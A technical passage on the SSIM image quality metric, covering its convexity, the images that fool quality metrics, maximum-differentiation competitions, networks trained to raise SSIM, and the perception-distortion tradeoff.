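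For flat images S₂ is 1, so the last column of the table shows √(1 − S₁). The two steps now add up to 0.1287, slightly more than the direct distance of 0.1280. The ten steps from grey 100 to grey 200 add up to 0.490, so the direct loss can't exceed 0.490², or 0.24. The SSIM against the original must therefore be at least 0.76, and it is actually 0.80.

The two distances can be combined into one by adding them, taking the larger, or taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

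D = √((1 − S₁) + (1 − S₂))

If two windows have the same average brightness, D equals √(1 − SSIM) exactly. Compression, blur and ordinary noise barely change the average, so the two are almost equal for most common kinds of damage. The change also doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Brunet, Channappayya and colleagues report in *Optimizing Image Quality* that the simple sum (1 − S₁) + (1 − S₂) did slightly better than SSIM in a viewing experiment.

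*Geodesics of the Structural Similarity index* (Brunet, Vass and colleagues, 2012) states that neither 1 − SSIM nor its square root satisfies the triangle inequality. This is right for 1 − SSIM, as the three greys show, but wrong for the square root under the standard formula. S₁ and S₂ are both positive-definite kernels, so each equals the inner product of two vectors, one computed from each window. Products and averages of such kernels are also positive-definite kernels. The SSIM of two whole images is therefore the inner product of two unit vectors, and √(1 − SSIM) is the straight-line distance between those vectors divided by √2. A program that tracks drift can therefore add up the values of √(1 − SSIM).

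The same 2012 paper uses these distances to find the shortest path between two images, measured in very small steps. Without the constants, average brightness along this path changes by a fixed ratio at each step instead of a fixed number of levels. The paper suggests using the path for cross-fades in slideshows, because blending pixel values evenly doesn't look like an even change.

### Convex and quasi-convex functions

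A function f is convex if its value at a mixture of two images is never higher than the same mixture of its values. For every t between 0 and 1:

f(t·x + (1 − t)·z) ≤ t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(z)

The graph of such a function is shaped like a bowl, so any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. Quasi-convexity is a weaker condition, which only requires that the value at the mixture is no higher than the larger of the two values:

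f(t·x + (1 − t)·z) ≤ max(f(x), f(z))

The function √|x| is quasi-convex but not convex. It falls towards zero from both sides, but its slope gets shallower further from zero. Any strict local minimum of a quasi-convex function is also its global minimum, although the function can have flat stretches where a search has no slope to follow.

With the reference fixed, the luminance loss 1 − S₁ is convex from black up to √3 (about 1.73) times the reference mean, according to Brunet and colleagues. For a reference of grey 100, that limit is about grey 173. Beyond it, the loss is no longer convex because it rises more and more slowly, but it is still quasi-convex because it keeps rising.

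The weak slopes matter most in dark areas. Against a reference of grey 10, moving from grey 20 to 21 raises the loss by 0.024, while moving from 200 to 201 raises it by only 0.0005. A search starting at grey 200 is much further from the target but gets a signal about 48 times weaker. With MSE, the slope increases with distance from the target.

The loss 1 − S₂ is convex near the reference. Once any difference in average brightness is removed, the convex region includes every error with a standard deviation below √3 − 1 (about 0.73) times that of the reference. For a texture with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, the error can have a standard deviation of up to about 37 levels. If C₂ is negligible, every window with an S₂ above 0.87 is in this region, so both losses are bowl-shaped around any fairly good match.

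Further out, 1 − S₂ is quasi-convex wherever S₂ is at least zero (Otero, La Torre and colleagues, 2020, *Optimization of Structural Similarity in Mathematical Imaging*). Where S₂ is negative, so that light and dark have largely swapped places, the loss is quasi-concave.

### How multiplying and averaging spoil the shape

SSIM multiplies the two factors, which gives a total loss of:

1 − SSIM = (1 − S₁) + (1 − S₂) − (1 − S₁)·(1 − S₂)

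Unlike convexity, quasi-convexity isn't always preserved when functions are added, and the formula here also subtracts a product. Because SSIM multiplies S₁ by S₂, it can also reward the wrong brightness in windows where the pattern is inverted and S₂ is negative. If S₂ is −0.5 and the brightness is exactly right, SSIM is −0.5. If the brightness is wrong enough to reduce S₁ to 0.6, SSIM rises to −0.3. As long as S₂ stays negative, an optimiser gets a higher score for moving the brightness away from the reference.

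Averaging SSIM over windows causes a similar problem, even when the loss is quasi-convex in each window. Suppose the reference has two separate dark patches, both grey 10, and ignore windows that cover the boundary. One test image matches the left patch but has the right patch at grey 100, and another matches the right patch but has the left at grey 100. Each has an average SSIM of 0.60. An equal mix of the two images has both patches at grey 55, and its SSIM is only 0.35. Under a quasi-convex loss, the mixture could not score worse than both images. MSE improves from 4,050 to 2,025.

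Brunet and colleagues suggest scoring an image by its worst window instead of the average, because the maximum of several quasi-convex losses is also quasi-convex. They also argue that the eye is drawn to the most noticeable flaw. In the example, mixing the two images raises the worst patch's score from 0.20 to 0.35. Scoring by the worst window would also keep a badly damaged face from being averaged out in a large video frame. However, small changes elsewhere in the image wouldn't affect the score, so an optimiser would get feedback from only one window at a time.

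Otero and colleagues use the quasi-convexity that remains. They treat the image as a single window with an average of zero, so that only S₂ matters, and repeatedly ask whether any permitted image has a loss below a chosen level. Each question is a convex problem, and each answer halves the range that could contain the lowest loss. The loss is between 0 and 2, so eleven questions locate the lowest loss to within 0.001. The method needs the solution to correlate positively with the observed image, which is reasonable in image restoration. If the goal also includes a penalty, such as one for roughness, Otero and colleagues can no longer guarantee a unique best image.

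### Does the lack of convexity explain high scores for bad images?

SSIM is not convex. This affects how easily an optimiser can find a given image, but the image's score is the same however it was found. Non-convexity therefore doesn't imply that an optimiser can reach a high score with a bad image.

A convex metric can be very easy to game. Suppose a metric is the squared difference between the average brightness of two images. This function is convex, and any reasonable optimisation method will find a perfect score. But a plain grey rectangle with the same average brightness as a photograph also gets a perfect score, whatever the photograph shows.

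SSIM doesn't have this weakness on greyscale images. S₁ equals 1 only if the averages match, and S₂ equals 1 only if everything else matches, so a window scores 1 only when it is identical to the reference. A score very close to 1 also means that the error is small relative to the window's contrast. If the reference has a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, an S₂ of 0.99 allows an error of only about 3 levels. Lower scores allow much larger errors, and SSIM may not reflect damage that people notice. This comes from how SSIM weights errors, and a convex metric could weight them just as badly.

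Non-convexity can explain why a search gets stuck at a poor score. But if no window has a negative S₂, there is always a route to the reference along which the average SSIM never falls. Every pixel moves in a straight line towards its value in the reference, and neither S₁ nor S₂ falls in any window. A search may still miss this route if the slopes are too weak, if some windows start out inverted, or if the method doesn't use slopes.

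*Image-Based Benchmarking and Visualization for Large-Scale Global Optimization* (Harrison, Bidgoli and colleagues, 2020) tested whether particle swarm optimisation and differential evolution could reproduce a photograph of 30 by 30 pixels. Both methods keep a population of candidate images (here 100) and improve it by trial and error, without calculating gradients. With MSE as the goal, both produced nearly exact copies after 90,000 rounds, but with SSIM neither came close.

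The researchers blame the way SSIM links pixels, since changing one pixel affects the mean and contrast that the formula uses for the others. Another run used absolute error to score the left half of the picture and SSIM to score the right half. The SSIM half was much worse after 10,000 rounds but had improved considerably by 30,000, which suggests that the search was slow rather than stuck.

An error in the simplified formula that Harrison and colleagues print weakens the evidence. The formula has the product of the two standard deviations where the covariance should be, so a program using it would ignore the pattern completely. The error is probably only in the text, since the SSIM half did come to look more like the photograph.

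### Recovering the reference

A more direct way to examine a metric is to give an optimiser the reference, let it change any pixel, and look at the image it produces. Ding and colleagues did this with 17 full-reference metrics before training their networks. They started from two images, random noise and a JPEG-compressed copy of the reference, and used a gradient method to improve each metric's score.

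The score improved substantially in every case. Optimising MS-SSIM recovered the reference, as did optimising DISTS, a metric built on a neural network, and PAMSE and NLPD, two metrics that measure the visibility of errors. Optimising many of the others left obvious artefacts that differed from metric to metric, and in some cases made the JPEG look worse than before despite its better score. Ding and colleagues judged these results by eye.

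Ding and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to whether a metric is injective. Most metrics first convert each image into another form, such as a set of edge strengths or network features, and then compare the results. The conversion is injective if different images always give different results. Only the reference can then get a perfect score. If the conversion discards information, several images can give the same result, and the metric can't distinguish them. Ding and colleagues call such conversions "surjective", which means something else in mathematics, but their examples show that they mean non-injective.

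One example is GTI-CNN, a network that repeatedly filters the image, reduces its resolution and sets negative values to zero. This makes it tolerant of small shifts and rotations but discards a lot of detail. With such metrics, starting from a JPEG image generally gave better results than starting from noise, because the brightness of each area was already about right.

A metric can also lose information after it compares the two images. GMSD measures how well the edge strengths match at each point, then uses the standard deviation of those values as its score, where 0 is best. If the damage is equally severe everywhere, the standard deviation is 0 and the image gets a perfect score.

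Non-convexity could still have caused some of the failures. Ding and colleagues say that the searches ended either at local optima or at one of several equally good global optima, and only the latter is the metric's fault. Comparing the final score with the reference's own score distinguishes the two cases. If the bad image scores at least as high as the reference, the problem is the metric rather than the search.

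Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, report that VMAF, a trained metric that combines several simpler measures and is widely used for video, gives two identical still images a score of about 97.4, not 100. They then started from random noise and optimised VMAF directly until it reached 100. They describe the resulting image as "drastically poor", although it scored higher than a perfect copy of the reference.

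When the researchers optimised two of VMAF's components separately, VIF, which estimates how much of the reference's information survives, produced a recognisable picture with patches of leftover noise. ADM, a measure of lost detail, recovered almost nothing and filled the image with artificial patterns. When Kuznetsov and colleagues removed VMAF's usual upper limit and continued the search, the score reached 304.93. The image was noticeably closer to the original than the one that scored 100, but still visibly different. So besides discarding information, VMAF also scores some images above the reference.

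The SSIM formula gives a score of 1 only to the reference image, but a program that first converts colour images to grey or shrinks them loses this guarantee, because both steps can make different images identical. Ding and colleagues avoided the colour problem by scoring the red, green and blue channels separately.

### When the reference is out of reach

An optimiser that can set every pixel freely can maximise an injective metric only by reproducing the reference. An optimiser can therefore get a high score without the quality to match only if a constraint keeps it from reaching the reference, or if other images score at least as high as the reference, usually because the metric discards information.

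Such constraints are normal in practice. A video encoder has too few bits to store the original exactly, and a network that removes noise never receives the clean image it must produce. Both must choose among images that all contain errors, and the metric determines which errors are penalised least. For example, an optimiser benefits from moving noise into textured areas only if it can't remove the noise altogether. Convexity doesn't prevent this problem either. Ding and colleagues found that networks trained on simple injective metrics, including mean absolute error and MS-SSIM, tended to blur their outputs, much as MSE would.

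Zhang and colleagues found large differences even among metrics of the same injective design. They built six versions of DISTS on different networks and used each to train a system that enlarges pictures by a factor of four in each direction, a task in which the original can't be recovered exactly. They scored the results with four no-reference metrics, on a scale where the originals averaged 64.4. The six versions ranged from 42.0 to 59.4, while training on mean absolute error alone gave 52.0, so the lowest-scoring version did considerably worse than this simple baseline. Even the best version produced checkerboard artefacts, which are visible in the published examples. No viewers rated the pictures, so the exact order is uncertain.

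## Images that score the same on SSIM and look different

Very different kinds of damage can get the same SSIM score. For example, the half-flat, half-textured image described earlier scored the same with faint noise everywhere as with overwhelming noise in only the textured half. All the images that a metric scores the same against one reference form a level set. If the metric predicted perceived quality perfectly, every image in a level set would look equally good.

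The most direct test would compare the best-looking image in a level set with the worst-looking one. Nobody can look through every image in the set, so Wang and Simoncelli (2004), in *Stimulus Synthesis for Efficient Evaluation and Refinement of Perceptual Image Quality Metrics*, proposed using a second metric to select a pair instead. The second metric doesn't have to be good, as long as its scores differ from the first metric's in ways that people can check.

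They later named the method maximum differentiation (MAD) competition. It is unrelated to Most Apparent Distortion, a full-reference metric by Larson and Chandler that is also abbreviated MAD.

### An example with two numbers

Wang and Simoncelli introduce the method with a picture of a uniform square on a darker background. Two numbers describe the picture completely: the luminance (physical brightness) of the background, L₁, and that of the square, L₂. Two simple models predict how strong the contrast looks:

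M₁ = L₂ − L₁

M₂ = (L₂ − L₁) / L₁

On a graph of L₂ against L₁, every possible picture is a point. The level sets of M₁ are parallel lines at 45 degrees, while those of M₂ fan out from the origin, so one line of each kind crosses at any given picture. Suppose the display can produce luminances from 10 to 200, and the starting picture has a background of 40 and a square of 80. Following each line to the limits of the display gives two pairs:

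| Model held fixed | Background | Square | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 10 | 50 | 40 | 4 |
| M₁ | 160 | 200 | 40 | 0.25 |
| M₂ | 100 | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| M₂ | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

Viewers then pick the picture with the stronger contrast in each pair. If nearly everyone picks the first picture over the second, M₁ is wrong, because it predicts a tie. If their choices between the third and fourth split about evenly, the result is consistent with M₂.

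### The same search with images

An image with N pixels is a point in N dimensions instead of two, and no simple formula gives the ends of the level set. The program has to move along it in small steps. To compare SSIM with MSE, it works as follows:

1. Add random noise to a reference photograph and calculate both scores for the noisy image.
2. Calculate the gradient of each metric, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. Then remove the part of the SSIM gradient that would change MSE: G = G_SSIM − [(G_SSIM · G_MSE) / (G_MSE · G_MSE)] · G_MSE.
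3. Change the image slightly in the direction of G to raise SSIM, or in the opposite direction to lower it. Because the level set is curved, this changes MSE a little, so correct the image along the MSE gradient until MSE is back at its starting value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image hardly changes.
5. Swap the roles of the two metrics and start again from the same noisy image.

MAD Competition produces four images, two with the highest and lowest SSIM at a fixed MSE and two with the highest and lowest MSE at a fixed SSIM. *Reproducing Wang and Simoncelli, 2008 (MAD Competition)*, a page in the documentation for the image-synthesis library plenoptic, gives the scores from one run of the original code. The noisy photograph had an MSE of 128 and an SSIM of 0.818. SSIM ranged from 0.744 to 0.993 with MSE fixed, and MSE ranged from 107 to 1,046 with SSIM fixed, a difference of 9.9 decibels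 in PSNR. MSE was still rising by more than 20 per recorded step when the run ended, so the full range must be wider.

MSE can grow so much partly because an image's SSIM score is the unweighted average of its windows' scores. Once a window scores about zero, distorting it further can barely lower the image's score, and the program can make up the loss by improving other windows.

Wang and Simoncelli's published examples fit this explanation. They started from a noisy image with an MSE of 1,024 and held SSIM fixed. The image with the highest MSE had extremely noticeable damage concentrated in a few regions and looked worse overall than the one with the lowest MSE, although both had obvious artefacts. The pair with equal MSE differed even more. One image had very high quality, while the other had lost many important structures. Both metrics had failed, so the researchers set out to measure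 which was worse.

### The viewing experiment

The experiment used ten reference photographs and ten noise levels, with the variance doubling from 1 to 512. This produced 400 synthesised images in 200 pairs. Five people, one of them an author, saw every pair twice alongside the original and picked the higher-quality image, with no time limit. This gave 100 choices at each noise level for each metric held fixed.

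At low noise levels, people's choices were no better than chance for either kind of pair. At medium and high levels, they could tell the equal-MSE pairs apart much more reliably than the equal-SSIM pairs. Images with the same score should be hard to rank, so SSIM did better than MSE on this test.

Part of SSIM's advantage came from disagreement among the viewers. At high noise levels, they disagreed widely about which of two equal-SSIM images was better. If half the viewers prefer each image, the result is 50 per cent, the same as if nobody could see a difference. SSIM's tie would then match the average opinion but be wrong for every individual viewer. Five people are too few to show how a larger group would divide.

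The winning version of SSIM may also differ from the standard one. The paper's appendix defines SSIM with 8 by 8 windows and a weighted average that favours high-contrast windows, instead of the usual plain average.

In their 2004 paper, Wang and Simoncelli had tried a simpler weight for each window, σx² + σy² + C₂. With this change, the images with the lowest and highest MSE for the same SSIM no longer differed clearly in quality. But the change also makes SSIM much more like MSE. The weight is identical to the denominator of the combined contrast and structure term, so the two cancel. If the average brightness matches in every window, the loss becomes:

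1 − SSIM = (sum of the windows' MSEs) / (sum of σx² + σy² + C₂)

The weighted version is essentially the total squared error divided by one number for the whole image, so it loses most of SSIM's reduction in the penalty for errors in busy windows. Comparing it with MSE also reveals few of its faults, because the two metrics nearly agree.

### Why one failure counts for more than one pass

A metric that gives two images the same score predicts that they have the same quality. If people clearly prefer one, the prediction is wrong, regardless of how the program found the pair or whether a worse pair exists. The 2021 review *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* makes the same point when discussing efficiency, noting that, in theory, a single counterexample is enough to fail a metric.

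If people see no difference, the metric may be right, the search may have stopped at a local optimum before reaching a revealing pair, or both metrics may have the same weakness. For example, if a program calculates SSIM and MSE on greyscale versions of colour images, neither gradient will lead the search to a colour change that leaves the grey values the same, even though anyone could see it.

No image metric is perfect, so a thorough search will probably find a counterexample to any of them. The size of the visible difference and the amount of initial noise needed to produce it are therefore more informative than the existence of a failure.

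### Choosing pairs from a collection

The original method needs gradients for both metrics, compares only two metrics at a time and can produce very unnatural images. Ma, Wu and colleagues, in *Group MAD Competition*, avoided these limits by searching a large collection of existing images. *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* (Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of this approach.

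Every metric first scores every image. The program then makes one metric the "defender" and groups the images into quality levels by that metric's scores. For each of the other metrics, called "attackers", it selects the two images within each level that the attacker scores furthest apart. People compare the two images in each pair, and every metric takes a turn as defender.

With M metrics and K quality levels, this gives M·(M − 1)·K pairs, however large the collection is. Ma and colleagues tested 16 metrics at six levels, giving 1,440 pairs. Their collection of 99,624 images consisted of 4,744 photographs and 20 damaged versions of each, made with JPEG compression, JPEG2000 compression, noise and blur. Thirty-one people judged the pairs, and the researchers excluded one person as unreliable.

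In one pair, both images had an SSIM score of 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 that the researchers had fitted to human ratings. Their MS-SSIM scores were 78 and 13, and their quality was drastically different. The researchers also used SSIM to choose two images with the same MS-SSIM score. Those images had SSIM scores of 53 and 13 but looked about equally good. No optimiser had altered any of these images.

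MS-SSIM came first overall, while plain SSIM finished below PSNR, the reverse of its earlier win over MSE. In the original method, both images in a pair come from the same photograph, but in the group version they can come from different ones, so a metric also has to score different subjects consistently. SSIM may do badly at this because the same noise lowers its score far more in a smooth picture than in a textured one.

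The ranking also depends on the image collection. When the researchers ran the competition on CSIQ, a smaller collection with human ratings, the ranking correlated at about 0.95 with a conventional ranking on the same images. It correlated less with the ranking from the large collection, at 0.62 for attacking and 0.73 for defending.

### Tests of learned metrics

Metrics trained on human ratings generally did poorly in this competition despite excellent results on standard collections. Ma and colleagues suspect they were overfitted because the training images covered too little of what real photographs contain. *Image Quality Assessment: Integrating Model-Centric and Data-Centric Approaches* (2022) compares nine learned no-reference metrics on 720 pairs, and counts a metric as overfitted if it does well on standard collections but badly in the group competition.

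Researchers still use the group version to test learned metrics:

- In *DEFNet* (2025), a learned metric called UNIQUE misjudged some images at both the low and the high end of its scale.
- In *HIFC-IQA* (2026), the trained metric DGQA gave the same score to fairly clear scenes and to images with heavy blocky artefacts.
- *Viewport-Unaware Blind Omnidirectional Image Quality Assessment* (2026) tests VUGA, a metric for 360-degree pictures. When VUGA defended, human ratings of the selected pairs differed by no more than 0.4 on average. VUGA found pairs with rating differences above 1.2 that its competitors scored about the same.
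- *SHAMISA* (2026) uses Ma and colleagues' collection, which has no human ratings for individual images, so its numerical results are gaps between the metrics' scores.

In each of these papers, the researchers tested their own new metric, and it outperformed the others. That is weak evidence that the new metric is better, because the researchers also chose the metrics to compare it with and the image pairs to print. The counterexamples are stronger evidence, because readers can look at the images and see that the competing metric was wrong.

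In *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data*, Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025) held PSNR fixed and synthesised images to score as close as possible to the reference on each of several metrics, including DISTS and their own metric, IEM. IEM compares the errors that a noise-removing network makes on noisy copies of the two images, and is trained without human ratings.

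At a PSNR of 10 decibels, which corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 81 grey levels, optimising IEM gave images without obvious artefacts, while optimising DISTS gave unrealistic ones. Optimising the older metrics produced unnatural artefacts even at 25 decibels. Some damage is unavoidable at a fixed PSNR, but the IEM images show that better-looking results were possible at the same PSNR. The researchers judged the images by eye. They say IEM is slow to calculate, which would limit its use as an optimisation goal.

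### Do such images occur in practice?

*Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2020) raises a common objection to synthesised images, that they may be highly unnatural and so reveal less about how metrics perform in real applications. Wang and Simoncelli accept that one might respond to such images by restricting a metric's use instead of rejecting it.

The objection holds when a fixed process produces the images and nobody uses the metric to choose among them. A camera that saves every photograph with the same JPEG settings will not produce damage arranged to suit SSIM. For those photographs, how well SSIM agrees with human ratings of similar JPEG images matters more than the worst image in a level set. The group version shows that ordinary damage can also produce misleading ties, but its pairs are extreme cases, because each attacker selects only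 one pair from the roughly 50 million possible in a quality level with 10,000 images.

The objection fails once an optimiser uses the metric as its goal. Raising SSIM while holding MSE fixed is the same kind of problem as raising SSIM within a limit on file size or on what a network can produce. In both cases, the program looks for the highest score among the images that the constraint allows, so images that would almost never arise by chance can become the normal output.

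Holographic displays are a practical example. Chen and colleagues explain that the image collections used to calibrate metrics contain damage such as blur, brightness changes and oversaturated colour, but lack the speckle patterns their optimiser produces. They know of no large set of human ratings that would allow a thorough recalibration. They instead tuned the weights of a simpler loss function while the hologram optimiser was running, so that the tuning included the kinds of images it makes. In their user study, people preferred the resulting holograms to those from the next best loss function 68 per cent of the time on average.

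An optimiser can reach only some of the images in a level set. A JPEG encoder, for instance, can't produce an arbitrary pattern of pixels. Wang and Simoncelli suggested in 2004 that the search could be limited to compressed images when the metric is meant for compression. This makes the search a realistic test of the metric, because the encoder could also produce any bad image the search finds.

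## What networks learn when trained to raise SSIM

A network that restores images estimates the original from a damaged copy. Many different originals could have produced the same copy, so no single estimate can match them all. During training, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to raise its average score over many thousands of estimates, so the network learns to produce the estimate that scores best on average across the possible originals.

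### Why blur scores well

Suppose the damage has erased a faint texture, such as distant grass, with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 grey levels). The network can infer that grass belongs there and how strong its texture should be, but not where the light and dark spots fall. If the network gets the average brightness right, only the contrast and structure terms matter.

If the network leaves the area flat, the variance of its output and the covariance are both zero:

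c·s = 58.52 / (25 + 58.52) = 0.70

If it paints in a different but equally realistic grass texture, the variance matches the original's, but the spots fall in unrelated places. The covariance is then zero on average:

c·s = 58.52 / (25 + 25 + 58.52) = 0.54

The flat patch wins easily, although most viewers would presumably find the invented grass more convincing.

The same holds for any texture the network can't recover. If the reference has variance σ², the output has variance v and the covariance averages zero, the expected score is:

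E[c·s] = C₂ / (σ² + v + C₂)

The covariance in a single window can be positive or negative by chance, but it appears only in the numerator of the SSIM formula, so these chance effects cancel out on average. Extra variance in the output only enlarges the denominator. The expected score is therefore highest when v is zero, which means a smooth patch. The flat patch also has the lower MSE, at 25 compared with 50 for the invented texture.

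The incentive is strongest for faint textures. The flat patch outscores the invented one by the most, 0.17, when the texture has a standard deviation of about 6.4 grey levels. For a strong texture with a standard deviation of 50, the flat patch scores 0.023 and the invented one 0.012, so the choice barely affects the image's average.

SSIM and MSE part ways when the network can recover some of the detail. Suppose it can predict a fraction k of the texture's variance, and multiplies that predictable part by a before outputting it. If C₂ is small enough to ignore:

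c·s = 2·a·k / (1 + a²·k)

If a network can predict a fraction k of the original's variance and multiplies that predictable part by a, SSIM is highest when a = 1/√k, which gives the output as much contrast as the original. MSE is lowest when a = 1. If k is a quarter, doubling the predictable part raises SSIM from 0.4 to 0.5 but also raises the MSE by a third. Where some detail survives, training on SSIM should therefore keep more contrast than training on MSE, because it exaggerates the detail that the network can predict.

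### Edge noise and dull colours

In *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks*, Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015) trained what they believed were the first networks to use SSIM as a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Their main task was to clean up simulated raw camera data, which is noisy and records only one of the three colours at each pixel. They trained the same small network with each of several losses on 700 photographs and tested it on 40 others. MS-SSIM preserved contrast in finely detailed areas better than the other losses, as we would expect from the calculation above.

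The networks trained on plain SSIM left noise around edges, where high variance in the window makes the score less sensitive to it. Zhao and colleagues used Gaussian windows with standard deviations of 5 and 9 pixels instead of the usual 1.5, and the wider window left a wider halo of noise. Narrower windows shrank the halo but brought back blotches in flat areas such as sky.

Training on MS-SSIM, which combines several window sizes, removed the edge noise but made the colours duller. Zhao and colleagues trace this to the luminance term, which penalises errors only lightly in bright areas. If the blue channel of a sky drops from 230 to 215, for example, the term falls by only 0.0023. The colours drifted even though the team had given this term its full weight, by setting to 1 all the exponents, including the one that normally weakens it.

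Their remedy was a mixed loss that gives MS-SSIM a weight of 0.84 and mean absolute error a weight of 0.16. Mean absolute error penalises a 15-level mistake equally in a bright sky and in a shadow. The mixed loss scored best on every metric they reported in all three tasks, but no viewers rated the images.

One of those tasks was to repair heavily compressed JPEG images, and its results look odd at first:

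| Image | MS-SSIM | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired JPEG | 0.9672 | 32.60 |
| Network trained on MSE | 0.9692 | 32.73 |
| Network trained on mean absolute error | 0.9714 | 32.96 |
| Network trained on MS-SSIM | 0.9674 | 27.66 |
| Network trained on the mixed loss | 0.9734 | 33.25 |

The network trained on MS-SSIM had the lowest MS-SSIM of the four, barely higher than that of the damaged files. This is a failure of optimisation rather than gaming, which would have raised the score. All four networks had the same architecture, so the MS-SSIM network could have used the weights that reached 0.9734, but training didn't find them. The loss also differed slightly from the reported metric, which may have contributed. To save time, Zhao and colleagues trained with five window sizes at full resolution instead of shrinking the image repeatedly.

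The PSNR column shows a weakness in MS-SSIM. Squared error tripled while MS-SSIM stayed the same, which fits the kind of colour shift that MS-SSIM hardly penalises.

Networks trained on MSE can fail in the same way. In the camera task, the network trained on mean absolute error reached a lower MSE than the one trained on MSE. MSE is convex in the pixel values but not in the network's weights, which are what training changes. When Zhao and colleagues continued training each network on the other's loss, both reached a lower MSE than before, which confirmed that the MSE network had been stuck.

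### Eleven metrics as training goals

Ding and colleagues largely avoided such failures by training every network on mean absolute error first and only then on the metric under test. Of the 44 networks, 43 came first on the metric they were trained on. The exception was in deblurring, where the networks trained on mean absolute error and on NLPD scored almost the same and produced similar-looking pictures. The 25 viewers were therefore judging the kind of picture that scores well on each metric.

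The tasks were hard enough to destroy detail. The noise had a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, the enlargement was fourfold in each direction, and the compressed images had at most a quarter of a bit per pixel. For each task, Ding and colleagues ranked the 11 networks by each metric and by the viewers' choices, then calculated the correlation between each metric's ranking and the viewers' ranking.

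For the nine metrics that don't use a neural network, 26 of the 36 correlations were below 0.4 and the highest was 0.60. With only 11 networks to rank, any correlation below about 0.62 could plausibly be due to chance, and that includes all 36. LPIPS and DISTS, which compare images using features from a neural network, reached 0.78 to 0.89 on deblurring, enlargement and compression, but only 0.71 and 0.35 on denoising.

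A metric's tendency to overrate the network trained on it can explain a good part of this. Suppose a metric ranks ten networks exactly as people do, but gives first place to an eleventh, trained on that metric, which people rank last. That single error cuts the rank correlation from 1 to 0.5. Metrics of similar design may make the same error, since they may fail to penalise the same damage.

People preferred the networks trained with MS-SSIM or mean absolute error for denoising, and those trained with LPIPS or DISTS for the other three tasks. Ding and colleagues point out that denoising mainly requires a network to separate signal from noise, while the other tasks require it to produce detail that the input no longer contains. Training that favours smooth guesses does the most harm when the input lacks that detail.

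Optimising for each metric damaged the images in a different way. In the table below, CW-SSIM is a version of SSIM that tolerates small shifts, while FSIM, VSI and GMSD rely heavily on the strength of local edges.

| Training goal | Typical damage | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, MS-SSIM, NLPD | Blur | A cautious guess, close to the average of all possible originals |
| CW-SSIM | Blur, and repeating patterns in compressed images | Perhaps its tolerance of small shifts |
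| FSIM, VSI, GMSD | Ringing along edges | False ripples with the right gradient statistics |
| Most Apparent Distortion | White dots | Too few image statistics to rule the dots out |
| VIF | Exaggerated local contrast | Normalisation that uses only the reference's statistics |
| LPIPS, DISTS | Leftover noise in smooth areas | Noise that passes for texture |

Optimising for GMSD, which does not measure local brightness, also made pictures darker, and optimising for NLPD gave compressed images a red tint. Ding and colleagues suspect that MS-SSIM and NLPD cause colour errors partly because they were designed for greyscale images.

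They caution that the kind of damage also depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the training method. The table therefore describes the damage that appeared under these metrics in one set of experiments, and training another network might expose different weaknesses.

### The perception–distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that no full-reference metric can guarantee realistic outputs once the input has lost information, so replacing SSIM with a better full-reference metric may not cure blur.

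Their proof separates two quantities. Distortion is the average of any full-reference measure Δ between the original X and the output X̂. What they call perceptual quality ignores the individual original and compares the distribution of all outputs with that of natural images:

distortion = E[Δ(X, X̂)]

perception index = d(p_X, p_X̂)

Lower is better for both. The term d is a divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are the same. In an experiment that shows observers a real image half the time and a restored one otherwise, their best possible success rate at telling which is which is ½ + ½·d when d is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

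A single pixel is enough to show the conflict. Suppose the pixel is black (0) in 70 per cent of originals and white (1) in the rest, and the damaged image contains no clue about which it was. A restorer has at least three options:

| Output | MSE | Wrong pixels | Best success rate at spotting restored pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey 0.3 every time | 0.21 | 100% | 100% |
| Black every time | 0.30 | 30% | 65% |
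| White at random, 30% of the time | 0.42 | 42% | 50% |

Minimising MSE gives a grey that never occurs in the originals. Minimising the number of wrong pixels always gives black, which is believable, but never white. Only the random guess produces the right mixture, and it scores worse on both measures of distortion. Blau and Michaeli found the same two failures with noisy pictures of handwritten digits and blank squares. Minimising MSE blurred the digits, while choosing the most probable image produced more blank squares as the noise increased.

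Their main theorem concerns the best perception index that any restorer can reach without exceeding a distortion of D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

P(D) never rises as D increases, because any restorer that meets a tighter distortion limit also meets a looser one. If d is convex in its second argument, as most common divergences are, then P(D) is convex too. The proof takes the best restorers for two distortion limits and chooses between them with a weighted coin toss. The combined restorer's distortion is at most the weighted average of the two limits, and its output distribution is a weighted mixture of the two original ones. Because d is convex, the mixture's index is at most the weighted average of the two original indices.

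The curve is therefore steepest at the low-distortion end. If a network is close to the limit and already has very low distortion, reducing distortion slightly further makes its outputs much less realistic.

This theorem would still hold if the curve were flat and there were no tradeoff. Blau and Michaeli address that possibility with another theorem, which shows that no measure can have a single best restorer whose outputs keep the right distribution even after small changes in how often each input occurs. Such a restorer would have to pick at random among the originals that fit each input. A random pick is optimal only if all those originals are equally good outputs, but then always picking the same one would be just as good, so the restorer would not be the only best one. If several restorers tie for best, at least one of them gets the distribution wrong.

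*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) treats this as a strong argument that artefacts will not disappear as distortion measures improve. It adds that the severity of the conflict depends on the measures chosen.

Perfect realism requires at most twice the minimum MSE, a loss of 3 decibels of PSNR. Picking at random among the originals that fit the input, weighted by their probability, gives exactly the right distribution at that MSE. The MSE doubles because the squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution averages twice the distribution's variance. The invented grass was such a draw, so its MSE was 50 instead of 25. Its loss on the contrast and structure terms was 0.46, up from 0.30.

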